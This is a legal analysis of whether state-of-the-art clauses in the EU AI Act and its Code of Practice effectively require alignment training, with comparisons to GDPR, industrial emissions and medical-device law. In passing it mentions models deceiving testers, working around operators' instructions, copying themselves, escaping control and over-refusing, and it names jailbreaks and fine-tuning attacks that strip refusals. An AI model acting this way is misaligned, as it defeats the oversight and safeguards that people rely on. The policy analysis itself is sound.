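# State-of-the-art clauses in EU AI law as an indirect way of requiring alignment methods

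## The legal duties and the alignment methods at issue

A state-of-the-art clause is a legal provision that sets a duty by reference to the current level of technology, without naming a technique. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains several such clauses, some of which affect the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. These companies use alignment methods, which are ways of training a model to behave as its developer intends. The Act does not require any particular method, but a state-of-the-art clause could still put pressure on developers to adopt one. If almost all of them use a method, a developer that does not may struggle to show that its own work is up to date. The strength of this pressure depends on the wording of the duties, the documents that fill in the detail, and what the European Commission, which supervises these developers,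 can do about a breach.

### The models and the duties

The Act's heaviest duties for models apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. One of its examples is a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop.

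A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. *Recital 111*, an explanatory recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the field advances. Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). When the Commission makes its own decision, it considers a longer list of criteria, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its number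 of users. Releasing a model openly does not remove it from the category. Open-source models are generally exempt from some duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those with systemic risk carry the additional obligations too.

Those obligations fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Article 55(1), in the adopted text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, gives providers of these models four duties:

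- to evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
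- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The phrase "state of the art" appears in the first duty, which concerns testing. Training a model to behave well fits most naturally under the second duty, which requires mitigation but does not specify the means. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the purpose of the listed duties is that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks and take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. That lifecycle includes training, so a provider cannot treat training as a private matter that takes place before the law applies.

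The duties under Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transitional rule for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date and lists the chapters that began to apply earlier. Chapter IX, which contains the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, is not on that list, and the article on fines for these providers also did not apply until the general date. The amendments of July 2026 left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

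### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that it meets these duties. It can follow a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), in which case it is presumed to comply. Until such a standard exists, it can rely on a code of practice. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

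The relevant code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, reproduces that chapter's ten commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to write a safety and security framework, analyse each systemic risk, decide on that basis whether to go ahead with a model, and report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises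 general-purpose models. Commitment 5, which comes closest to training, commits signatories to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations" throughout the model's life. A safety mitigation is a measure that lowers the risk from a model's behaviour or use. Training is only one such measure, and others include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and restricting who may use it.

The Code is voluntary and has modest legal weight. Its own statement of objectives says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity. This contradicts an earlier reading by the law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), that signing should bring a presumption of compliance.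 The same law removed the Commission's power, under the 2024 text of Article 56(6), to approve a code and give it general validity across the Union, so the Commission can no longer make the Code a rule for everyone by approving it. The Commission can still use the Code as a point of comparison when it judges whether the alternative means of a company that has not signed are adequate.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's list, as it stood in September 2026, is shorter, with 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. On alignment, it is in the same position as the full signatories. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that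 it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

Signing still has practical advantages. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is an early version of the argument that a voluntary rule can be binding in practice. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, since at least one large developer judged that it could decline.

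### How the alignment methods work

Developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting model can continue an insult as readily as a polite answer, and it will complete a recipe for a poison as it would any other recipe. Developers then use alignment methods to train the model further, changing which continuations it is likely to produce.

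Learning from human feedback uses people's choices as the training signal. Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers written by people. They then show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. They use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard formulation fits the scores to the choices with the equation P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and the further A's score exceeds B's, the closer the probability is to one. The developers then adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, so that its answers earn high scores. They subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because otherwise it tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. A common variant,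 direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Learning from AI feedback replaces many of the human choices with a model's. The developer writes a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Those picks train a reward model, which is then used to train the main model, as with human feedback. People still write the principles, and in Anthropic's original version human raters still compared answers for helpfulness.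 The AI feedback replaces human labels on harmful content, which are slow to collect and unpleasant to produce.

A third method trains a model to reason over a safety specification, the developer's document setting out which requests the model should meet, which it should refuse and how. OpenAI published such a method in 2024 as deliberative alignment. It needs a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The developers give the model a request and the relevant part of the specification, and collect reasoning that applies the rules to the request. A second model, also given the specification, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers without the specification, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. A round of reinforcement learning follows, in which the grading model supplies the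 score. Training on human or AI feedback conveys the rules only through examples of better and worse answers, whereas this method also teaches the model their text.

Refusal training has the narrower aim of making a model decline certain requests. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals. They also pair harmless requests that look similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer, with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals starts to refuse too much. They can train the model on these pairs directly or use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Refusal training overlaps with the other methods because the term describes the behaviour a developer wants, and human feedback, AI feedback and a safety specification are all possible ways to get it. A rule requiring refusal training would leave a provider free to choose among them.

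All of these methods depend on a person or model being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. That becomes difficult when a model writes a proof or a large computer program that its raters cannot check. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise models more capable than themselves. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides which argued better. The hope is that a lay judge can spot a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. Other proposals have a model critique an answer, or break a hard question into parts that people can check. These methods are expensive because a single judgement may take several long exchanges between models and then the time of an attentive reader, whereas ordinary feedback takes one quick comparison. The expense matters legally because it slows a method's spread, so providers take longer to generally accept it as good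 practice, and because a provider can cite it as a reason for not using the method.

### Where the Act mentions alignment

Alignment appears in the Act first as a risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists dangers that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The list also includes weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties, but this one helps define systemic risk, which Article 55(1) obliges providers to assess and mitigate. A provider whose model might escape its control can therefore hardly argue that such risks lie outside the Act. It can still argue about the remedy, since recital 110 does not cover how to train a model.

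Annex XI of the AI Act requires some providers to describe their alignment methods, but it does not require them to use any. The annex lists the technical documentation that a provider must keep and give to the AI Office on request. Under Section 2, in the 2024 text published by the Council of the European Union, providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed description of their adversarial testing and of model adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". This applies only "where applicable", so a provider that has used human feedback must describe how it did so, but one that has done no alignment training has nothing to report under that heading and does not breach the annex by leaving it out.

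The documentation can still show an official which common methods a provider left out. Section 1 of the annex, which covers every general-purpose model, requires a description of the training techniques, the key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made", and what the model is designed to optimise for. From this, an official can learn which methods the provider chose and why. The Commission may also amend the annex as technology develops, and could use that power to require more detail about alignment, though the annex would still only require documentation.

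The amendments of July 2026 name one method, refusal training. They prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that are not meant to produce such material but foreseeably do, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists refusal training among the safeguards providers could use, along with data cleaning, filters and usage restrictions, and treats safeguards as adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. This comes close to indirectly requiring a named method, but a provider may reach the same result with other tools. The prohibition is also in a different part of the Act from Article 55 and has no direct bearing on it.

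### When a method becomes a de facto requirement

A de facto requirement is a method that no law names but that a provider cannot in practice leave out. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The provider must justify the omission. Some duty, or some authority with the power to ask, makes it explain why it did without the method.
2. The justification is hard to give. The provider has no ready alternative that achieves the same result, and cost or unsuitability is not a good enough answer.
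3. Failure has consequences. If the explanation does not convince, the provider faces a fine, an order to change the model or a restriction on selling it.

If only some of the conditions hold, the law may favour a method without requiring it. A provider is under mild pressure at most if it can answer the question in a paragraph, or if it has no good answer but risks nothing by lacking one. Annex XI does not meet the first condition, because it requires a provider to describe what it did but not to justify what it did not do.

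The outcome also depends on how broadly one describes the method. A provider that trains its model with AI feedback and collects no human comparisons can explain that choice by pointing to its written principles and test results, so the second condition probably fails. A provider that releases a model trained only to predict text, and relies on filters alone, would find its choice much harder to explain, especially if customers can download the model and run it without the filters. The same legal wording could therefore make some alignment training practically unavoidable for such a model while leaving the provider free to choose between human feedback, AI feedback and a safety specification.

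## How similar clauses have worked in other European law

Long before the AI Act, European legislators tied duties to the current level of technology in fields such as nuclear power, industrial pollution, data protection and medical devices. Authorities and courts then had to work out what that level was. In some of these fields, a technique that no statute required became one that companies could not safely omit, while in others companies could still choose which techniques to use.

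### Why legislators refer to the state of the art

Technology changes faster than statutes do. If a law required a particular encryption method, companies would have to keep using it until the legislature amended the law, even after attackers had learned to break it. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, attributes the open wording of EU law to this problem. When a law refers to the state of the art instead, the duty rises as techniques improve, and legislators don't have to predict the improvements.

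The drawback of state-of-the-art clauses is uncertainty about what they require. Schmitz points out that EU laws on network security, data protection, telecommunications, machinery, radio equipment and medical devices all use the phrase "state of the art", but none gives it a standard definition. Someone other than the legislature therefore has to decide what it requires of a particular company at a particular time. The result depends on who decides, whether they may take cost into account, and which side has to prove its case.

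### Germany's three grades

The best-known ranking of such phrases comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. German law allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the constitutional court.

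In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the judges upheld the open wording. They distinguished three ways in which a statute can refer to technology:

- Generally accepted rules of technology: officials only have to find out what most practitioners think. A technique at this grade has proved itself in practice but need not be the best one, and the standard lags behind new developments.
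- State of technology (*Stand der Technik*, which translators usually render as "state of the art"): a technique can count before most practitioners have accepted it or confirmed it in practice. This keeps the duty closer to the front of development, but officials find it harder to establish the facts.
- State of science and technology: the latest scientific knowledge decides which precautions are necessary, even if no one sells the equipment yet. If a necessary precaution is not yet feasible, the authority must refuse the licence.

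Under all three, the authorities fill in the detail, and the courts do so if someone sues. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that parliament had passed this work to them. It reasoned that rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back technical development and so make people less safe.

In practice, the authorities rely heavily on experts. DVGW, the technical association of the German gas and water industry, describes official committees that write technical rules, with members from federal and state authorities, accident insurers, inspection bodies, standards organisations, science and industry. DVGW also reports the criticism that these committees are less open than private standard-setters, which let the public object to a draft. DVGW is itself a private standard-setter, so it stands to benefit from that comparison.

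These clauses differ in how much weight they give to cost. The official committees must aim for a high level of safety and consider economic circumstances only secondarily. For nuclear plants, the Federal Constitutional Court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still where the possible harm is more serious, but it allowed a licence despite some remaining risk. Schmitz argues that the state of technology is an objective test, so a company cannot lower the standard by citing its small budget. However, most statutes also require measures to be proportionate or appropriate, and high costs can justify a departure from the standard under that requirement.

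The Kalkar decision did not make any named technique compulsory. Courts come closest to requiring one at the lowest grade, where they presume that technical standards, such as those of the German standards body DIN, reflect the generally accepted rules unless a party proves otherwise. Departing from a DIN standard is not in itself illegal, but a builder who does so may have to explain why the alternative is as good.

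A technique can also move between grades without a change in the statute. According to TeleTrusT, a German IT security association that Schmitz cites, a technique begins in research, reaches the state of the art when it comes to market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as its use spreads. If experts stop recognising it, companies can no longer rely on it. The borders between grades are hard to locate, and a judge may have to take sides in a dispute between engineers.

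German statutes contain about forty such formulas, according to a count that DVGW reports, and the ranking helps lawyers compare them. Schmitz argues that the ranking also works for EU law because it does not depend on the field. This is a scholar's proposal and does not bind EU courts. The Code has its own definitions for the companies that sign it.

### Best available techniques for industrial plants

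The Industrial Emissions Directive uses a related phrase, "best available techniques". It covers large polluting sites such as power stations, refineries and intensive pig farms, which need a permit from a national authority. EUR-Lex's consolidated text, *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines the best techniques as those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole. A technique is available if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions and the operator has reasonable access to it.

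The directive sets out a process for turning this phrase into numerical emission levels. The Commission organises an exchange of information with member states, industry and environmental groups. The resulting reference document describes the techniques in use and the emissions plants achieve with them. The Commission then adopts the document's conclusions as a formal decision, which includes ranges of emission levels for plants that use the best available techniques. National authorities must set permit limits that keep each plant's emissions from exceeding those levels. After the conclusions on a plant's main activity are published, the authorities have four years to update its permit and make sure the plant complies.

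Authorities must base the limits on these techniques "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". The United Kingdom's copy of the older text, *Provisions for Activities Listed in Annex I*, already contains this rule. An operator may meet its limits with equipment that the reference document does not mention. But if only one technique can reach the required level, the freedom to choose another has little practical value.

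The system can also rule a technique out. In 2013 the Commission adopted conclusions for chlorine production, which some plants still carried out in cells containing mercury. The conclusions stated that the mercury process could not count as a best available technique under any circumstances, and listed three other types of cell that could. Plants had until December 2017 to convert, and operators could choose the replacement.

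A 2024 revision made the emission limits stricter. It entered into force on 4 August 2024, and the deadline for member states to write it into national law is 1 July 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1785* (2024). Under the old wording, which Lawplayer reprints, an authority only had to ensure that emissions did not exceed the levels in the conclusions. It must now set the strictest limit that the plant can achieve with the best available techniques. For example, if the range for a pollutant was 50 to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, an authority could once have set the limit at 150 without further inquiry. The operator must now analyse whether its plant can reach 50 and demonstrate the best overall performance the plant can achieve. The revision still does not name a technique, but it makes weaker ones harder to justify.

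Cost matters at two stages. When experts decide whether a technique is available, they consider whether the industry as a whole can afford it. An individual plant can then obtain a looser limit, but only if its location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make the costs disproportionate to the environmental benefits. An operator's weak finances do not qualify. The authority must record its reasons and reassess the exception at least every four years.

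### Data security under the GDPR

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that holds personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The organisation makes the first decision about which measures to take, and must consider both the state of the art and "the costs of implementation". The article lists encryption as an example, but only "as appropriate", so an organisation may do without it where the risk does not require it. National data protection authorities can investigate the organisation's decision and impose fines, and courts can review the decision.

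These authorities have nevertheless penalised the absence of specific measures, most clearly in cases about passwords. A service can store a password as a hash, a scrambled value from which an attacker cannot easily recover the original, and compare hashes when the user logs in. It therefore does not need to keep a readable copy. In 2018, hackers stole the email addresses and passwords of about 330,000 users of Knuddels, a German chat platform, which had stored the passwords in readable form. The company had used them for a filter that stopped users from sending their passwords to strangers. The authority in Baden-Württemberg fined Knuddels €20,000 despite this safety purpose. It kept the fine low partly because the company had cooperated and quickly improved its security.

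An organisation can breach Article 32 in this way even if no passwords are stolen. In September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €91 million after the company found that it had stored some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. The regulator did not find that outsiders had obtained them. Only part of the fine was for how the passwords were stored, because it also covered Meta's failure to report and document the problem properly.

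What the duty requires has also changed as technology has changed. In 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the energy company EDF €600,000 for several breaches of privacy law. In one of them, EDF had protected the passwords of more than 25,000 accounts with MD5, a once-common hash function that attackers can now defeat quickly. Hashing the passwords was not enough, because CNIL expected a method that still worked.

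Something similar has happened with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The best example comes from the United Kingdom, which kept the wording of Article 32 after leaving the EU. In March 2025 its Information Commissioner fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million. Attackers had entered a subsidiary's systems in 2022 through a customer account without multi-factor authentication and taken the data of 79,404 people. Advanced had installed multi-factor authentication on many of its systems but not all. The Commissioner also criticised how the company scanned for weaknesses and updated its software.

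These decisions do not make every missing measure unlawful. The leading ruling on Article 32 is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2023. The case followed a cyberattack on the Bulgarian tax agency that exposed the data of more than six million people. One of them claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, for her fear that someone would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate, and she appealed.

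The CJEU held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, because Article 32 requires organisations to manage risks, not to eliminate every breach. But in a claim for damages, an organisation such as the tax agency has to prove that its measures were appropriate. The judges based this on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. They added that victims would find it very difficult to obtain compensation if they had to prove that the measures were inadequate.

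A national court has to identify the risks and then examine whether the organisation's measures suited them, considering the state of the art, the cost and the circumstances. It must look at what the organisation did and how well it worked, not only at what the organisation says it intended. The CJEU also held that a court need not always order an expert report, and must still reach its own view if it does. *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), a case note in a data protection journal, describes the ruling as the CJEU's first to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements.

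The burden of proof matters most when an omission is obvious and hard to excuse. A company that stored passwords in readable form, for example, can offer little evidence in its defence. However, the CJEU held in *Deutsche Wohnen*, nine days before the Bulgarian ruling, that authorities may fine an organisation under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent breach. Investigations tend to begin after an incident, so published fines provide little information about companies that lacked the same measures but were never attacked.

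### Medical devices

Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation requires any risks from a device to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Regulation does not define this phrase. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, equates it with what experts currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. On that reading, the phrase is closer to Germany's "generally accepted rules of technology" than to its "state of technology", although the English wording suggests the reverse.

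The manufacturer makes the first assessment. For most devices above the lowest risk class, it must then convince a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to check products before sale. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. It does not list cost among the reasons for accepting a risk, so the argument that a measure is too expensive has less support in the text than it has under the GDPR.

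Annex I also ranks the types of protection. A manufacturer must first remove or reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms for the risks that remain, and finally warn users about whatever is left. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such ranking. If it did, a provider would find it harder to rely on filters around a model that it could have trained to behave better.

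The Regulation has made a development process, more than any single technique, close to compulsory. It requires manufacturers to develop software in line with the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management and testing. Most follow IEC 62304, an international standard on the software life cycle, although the Regulation does not mention it. A manufacturer that uses another process has to persuade the notified body that it is as good. IEC 62304 sets out which tasks to perform and what to record, but leaves the programming language and software design to the manufacturer.

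### When a technique hardened into a duty

Password hashing came closest to a legal requirement for four reasons. It is cheap because free software can do it, and mature because developers had used it for decades before the first GDPR fines. An inspector can verify it by looking at the user database. Security agencies had also recommended it for years, so no company could plausibly claim not to know about it. Multi-factor authentication has the same features to a slightly lesser degree, because it costs more to install everywhere and inconveniences users.

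The other fields support this pattern, with qualifications. Low cost matters mainly where the law takes cost into account. A nuclear operator may have to take very expensive precautions, because its licence depends on the state of science and technology. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, a technique can be expensive as long as the industry can afford it.

Almost all of these clauses take into account how mature a technique is. The Industrial Emissions Directive defines available techniques as those that an industry can already use at scale, and it has a separate category for emerging techniques, which industry has not yet developed commercially. The German nuclear standard is again the exception, since it can require a precaution that no one has yet built.

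How precisely an authority can state a duty depends on what it can verify. Environmental regulators can leave the choice of technique open because they can measure a factory's emissions. A data protection authority has no comparable measure of security, so it checks for known safeguards. Companies therefore face more pressure to adopt particular techniques under Article 32 of the GDPR than under the rules for factories, even though Article 32 is worded more loosely.

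A recommendation gives officials and judges something to compare a company with. It can come from the Commission, as with the reference documents, or from industry with an authority's support. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publicised guidelines by TeleTrusT in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* that help companies choose and document measures. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) considers it impossible to define the state of the art conclusively for every case, but it lets operators of critical infrastructure draft standards for their own sector and submit them for review. Schmitz warns that industry associations have an interest in winning approval for what they already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art.

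These four conditions describe a pattern in a few cases and are not a legal test. They work only together with the power to ask questions and impose penalties. Naming a measure in the text does not by itself make it mandatory. Article 32 names encryption, but organisations may still omit it where the risk is low.

### How alignment training compares

Basic alignment training costs little compared with the rest of a large model's development. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early model that learned from human feedback, and the reinforcement learning stage for its largest version used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, the model it was built on. Developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning, but much of that money goes toward improving reasoning and coding. A company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk would struggle to argue that it cannot afford to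 teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. It could argue more credibly that scalable oversight methods such as debate are too expensive.

Alignment methods are only partly mature. Commercial chatbots have used learning from human feedback since 2022, and training with AI feedback and refusal training are also in wide use. But these methods are much less reliable than a good hash function. Users still find wordings that get round a model's refusals, and anyone who can download a model can weaken the effect of these methods by training it further. A provider could therefore accept that a method is common but dispute that it is effective enough to count as a necessary safeguard.

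The comparison with earlier laws is weakest on verification. An official can check a provider's records to see whether it ran a stage of alignment training, much as an inspector can check whether passwords are hashed. Hashing is itself good evidence that passwords are protected, but to judge whether alignment training worked, the official would also need to know how the model behaves in untested situations, and a model that performs well in an evaluation may behave differently elsewhere. There is also no agreed unit of systemic risk, so regulators cannot set the equivalent of an emission limit and let providers choose any method that meets it.

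Official recommendations are also weak so far. The July 2026 amendments mention refusal training only as an option, and only in connection with the ban on certain sexual imagery. No authority has told providers of general-purpose models that it specifically expects them to train with human feedback, AI feedback or a safety specification.

Practice among competitors could partly make up for this. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that a company should adopt safety techniques established in the industry unless it has a compelling reason not to. He expects regulators to look unfavourably on a company that does the bare minimum while its peers do more. His argument is a prediction about how officials will reason, and it concerns high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately from models. Applied to models, it would be strongest against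 a provider that did no alignment training.

In the chlorine case, the Commission ruled out mercury cells and accepted three alternatives. In the password case, CNIL objected to MD5 but let EDF choose among stronger functions. By analogy, the AI Office could more easily reject the release of a model with no training against dangerous requests than require human feedback instead of AI feedback. Even if it objected to the lack of such training, the provider could try to show that filters and restricted access protect equally well, at least for a model that users cannot download.

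## Where the phrase appears and what it governs

How far a state-of-the-art clause can influence training depends on what the phrase describes, because a provider could meet a duty to test a model with up-to-date tools without meeting a duty to train it with up-to-date methods. In both the Act and the Code, the phrase mostly describes testing and risk analysis.

### The wording of Article 55

Point (a) of Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Here "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, not the model or its training. A provider whose model does badly on up-to-date tests has still complied with point (a), although it must then deal with the results under point (b).

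Point (b), which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, does not mention the state of the art, and point (d) requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Courts often treat such differences within one paragraph as deliberate, although the CJEU also considers a provision's context and purpose. Elsewhere in the rules for general-purpose models, the legislature did apply "state of the art" to the means of achieving a result. Article 53(1)(c), which Zacherl reproduces with the Code's copyright chapter, requires providers to identify and respect copyright holders' objections to data mining, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

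Point (a) requires tests that help a provider mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how the provider must mitigate them. A lawyer could still try to read the phrase into point (b), because point (a) ends by giving the purpose of adversarial testing as "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", which links the up-to-date tools to mitigation. But that link concerns only the purpose of the tests.

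A better argument relies only on the word "mitigate", not on the state of the art. If a provider uses a method that no longer works, it has arguably not mitigated the risk. To make this argument, the AI Office would have to show that a risk remained. Evidence that competitors use a newer method would not be enough.

### Where the Code uses the phrase

The Code uses the phrase more widely than the Act does. The table covers each place where the commitments, measures and appendices of the Safety and Security chapter describe a signatory's own work as state of the art. In most places, the wording is "at least" state of the art.

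| Provision | What the phrase describes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 1 and Measure 1.1 | The Safety and Security Framework, the signatory's plan for managing systemic risk | Required |
| Measure 1.3 | The Framework after an update | Required |
| Measure 3.2 | Evaluations of the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects | Required |
| Measure 3.3 | Methods for working out how a risk could lead to harm | Required |
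| Measure 3.4 | Methods for estimating how likely and how severe the harm is | Required |
| Measure 3.5 | Techniques for tracing inputs and outputs, such as watermarks | One example of monitoring after release |
| Appendix 2.2 | Short benchmarks comparing a model with one already treated as safe | Condition for lighter duties |
| Appendix 3.2 | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities and for keeping it from deceiving its testers | Required |
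| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for testing how well safety mitigations work | Required |

Apart from the Framework, everything in the table concerns finding out about risks. Appendix 3.3 comes closest to regulating training because it concerns safety mitigations, but it governs how a signatory tests them. A signatory could rely on a simple output filter as long as it attacked the filter with up-to-date techniques and took the results seriously. If simple mitigations keep failing such tests, signatories may still feel pressure to change how they train their models.

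The rules on updating reports are similar. Under Measure 7.6, signatories must revise their Model Report, the document they give the AI Office about each model, if they have reason to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The listed grounds include a development that materially improves "the state of the art of model evaluation methods", but not improvements in alignment methods. A competitor's better training method would therefore require a signatory to reopen its assessment only if the method cast doubt on the signatory's own safety case.

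### What Measure 5.1 asks for

The Code's rule on safety mitigations does not use the phrase at all. Measure 5.1 asks for mitigations that are "appropriate", a term that the glossary defines by whether a measure suits its purpose and which can cover best practice as well as the state of the art. Eight examples follow:

- filtering and cleaning the training data;
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs;
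- changing the model's behaviour, "such as fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses";
- giving users access in stages, for example by starting with vetted users;
- offering tools that other companies or people can use to reduce the risk;
- techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour;
- techniques for keeping groups of AI agents safe, such as identification and incident monitoring;
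- emerging mitigations, such as ways to make a model's reasoning transparent or to stop it from undermining its other safeguards.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, so the third example covers refusal training. Human feedback, AI feedback and training on a safety specification do not appear by name.

The glossary makes it hard to read these examples as requirements. It defines "including" as introducing a list that is open-ended but also "the minimum required" by the term before it. The first sentence of Measure 5.1 uses that word when it requires mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so robustness is compulsory. The list of techniques instead begins "Examples of safety mitigations are", which makes each technique optional.

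Measure 5.1 does not require signatories to consider its examples, so a signatory that never considered fine-tuning would not breach the measure for that reason alone. Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, does require signatories to "take into account the exemplary methods" in its list.

The compulsory part of Measure 5.1 can even count against relying on alignment training. The measure mentions jailbreaking, where users find wording that gets round a model's refusals, and fine-tuning attacks, where they train the refusals away. It also requires signatories to take their release strategy into account. If anyone can download a model, refusal training on its own may not be robust enough. The provider might do better to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or to keep the model on its own servers.

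Some parts of the Code make it awkward to leave a model's behaviour untouched. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, which the Code links to "misalignment with human intent or values". They may go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Filters that block recipes for weapons do little to stop a model that works around its operators' instructions. A signatory may therefore find it difficult to reach an acceptable level of risk for a highly capable model without some kind of training, but this would be because of the facts about the model.

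Measure 7.1 also requires the Model Report to state how the signatory intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise different instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The word "including" makes these points minimums, so a signatory must at least decide what behaviour it wants. It does not have to produce that behaviour by training. The Measure also requires the report to include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, and a provider could try to steer the model that way.

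### Named techniques for security

The drafters did name techniques in the security rules. Measure 6.2 requires "appropriate security mitigations", using the same adjective as Measure 5.1, but adds "including the security mitigations pursuant to Appendix 4". Under the glossary's definition of "including", the contents of the appendix are a minimum.

Appendix 4 pairs each objective with at least one technique. For example, to prevent unauthorised access to its network, a signatory uses multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and several other controls. To protect a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) in storage and transit, it uses encryption with at least 256-bit security. Data protection authorities already look for multi-factor authentication and encryption under the GDPR, and the Code lists both explicitly for its signatories.

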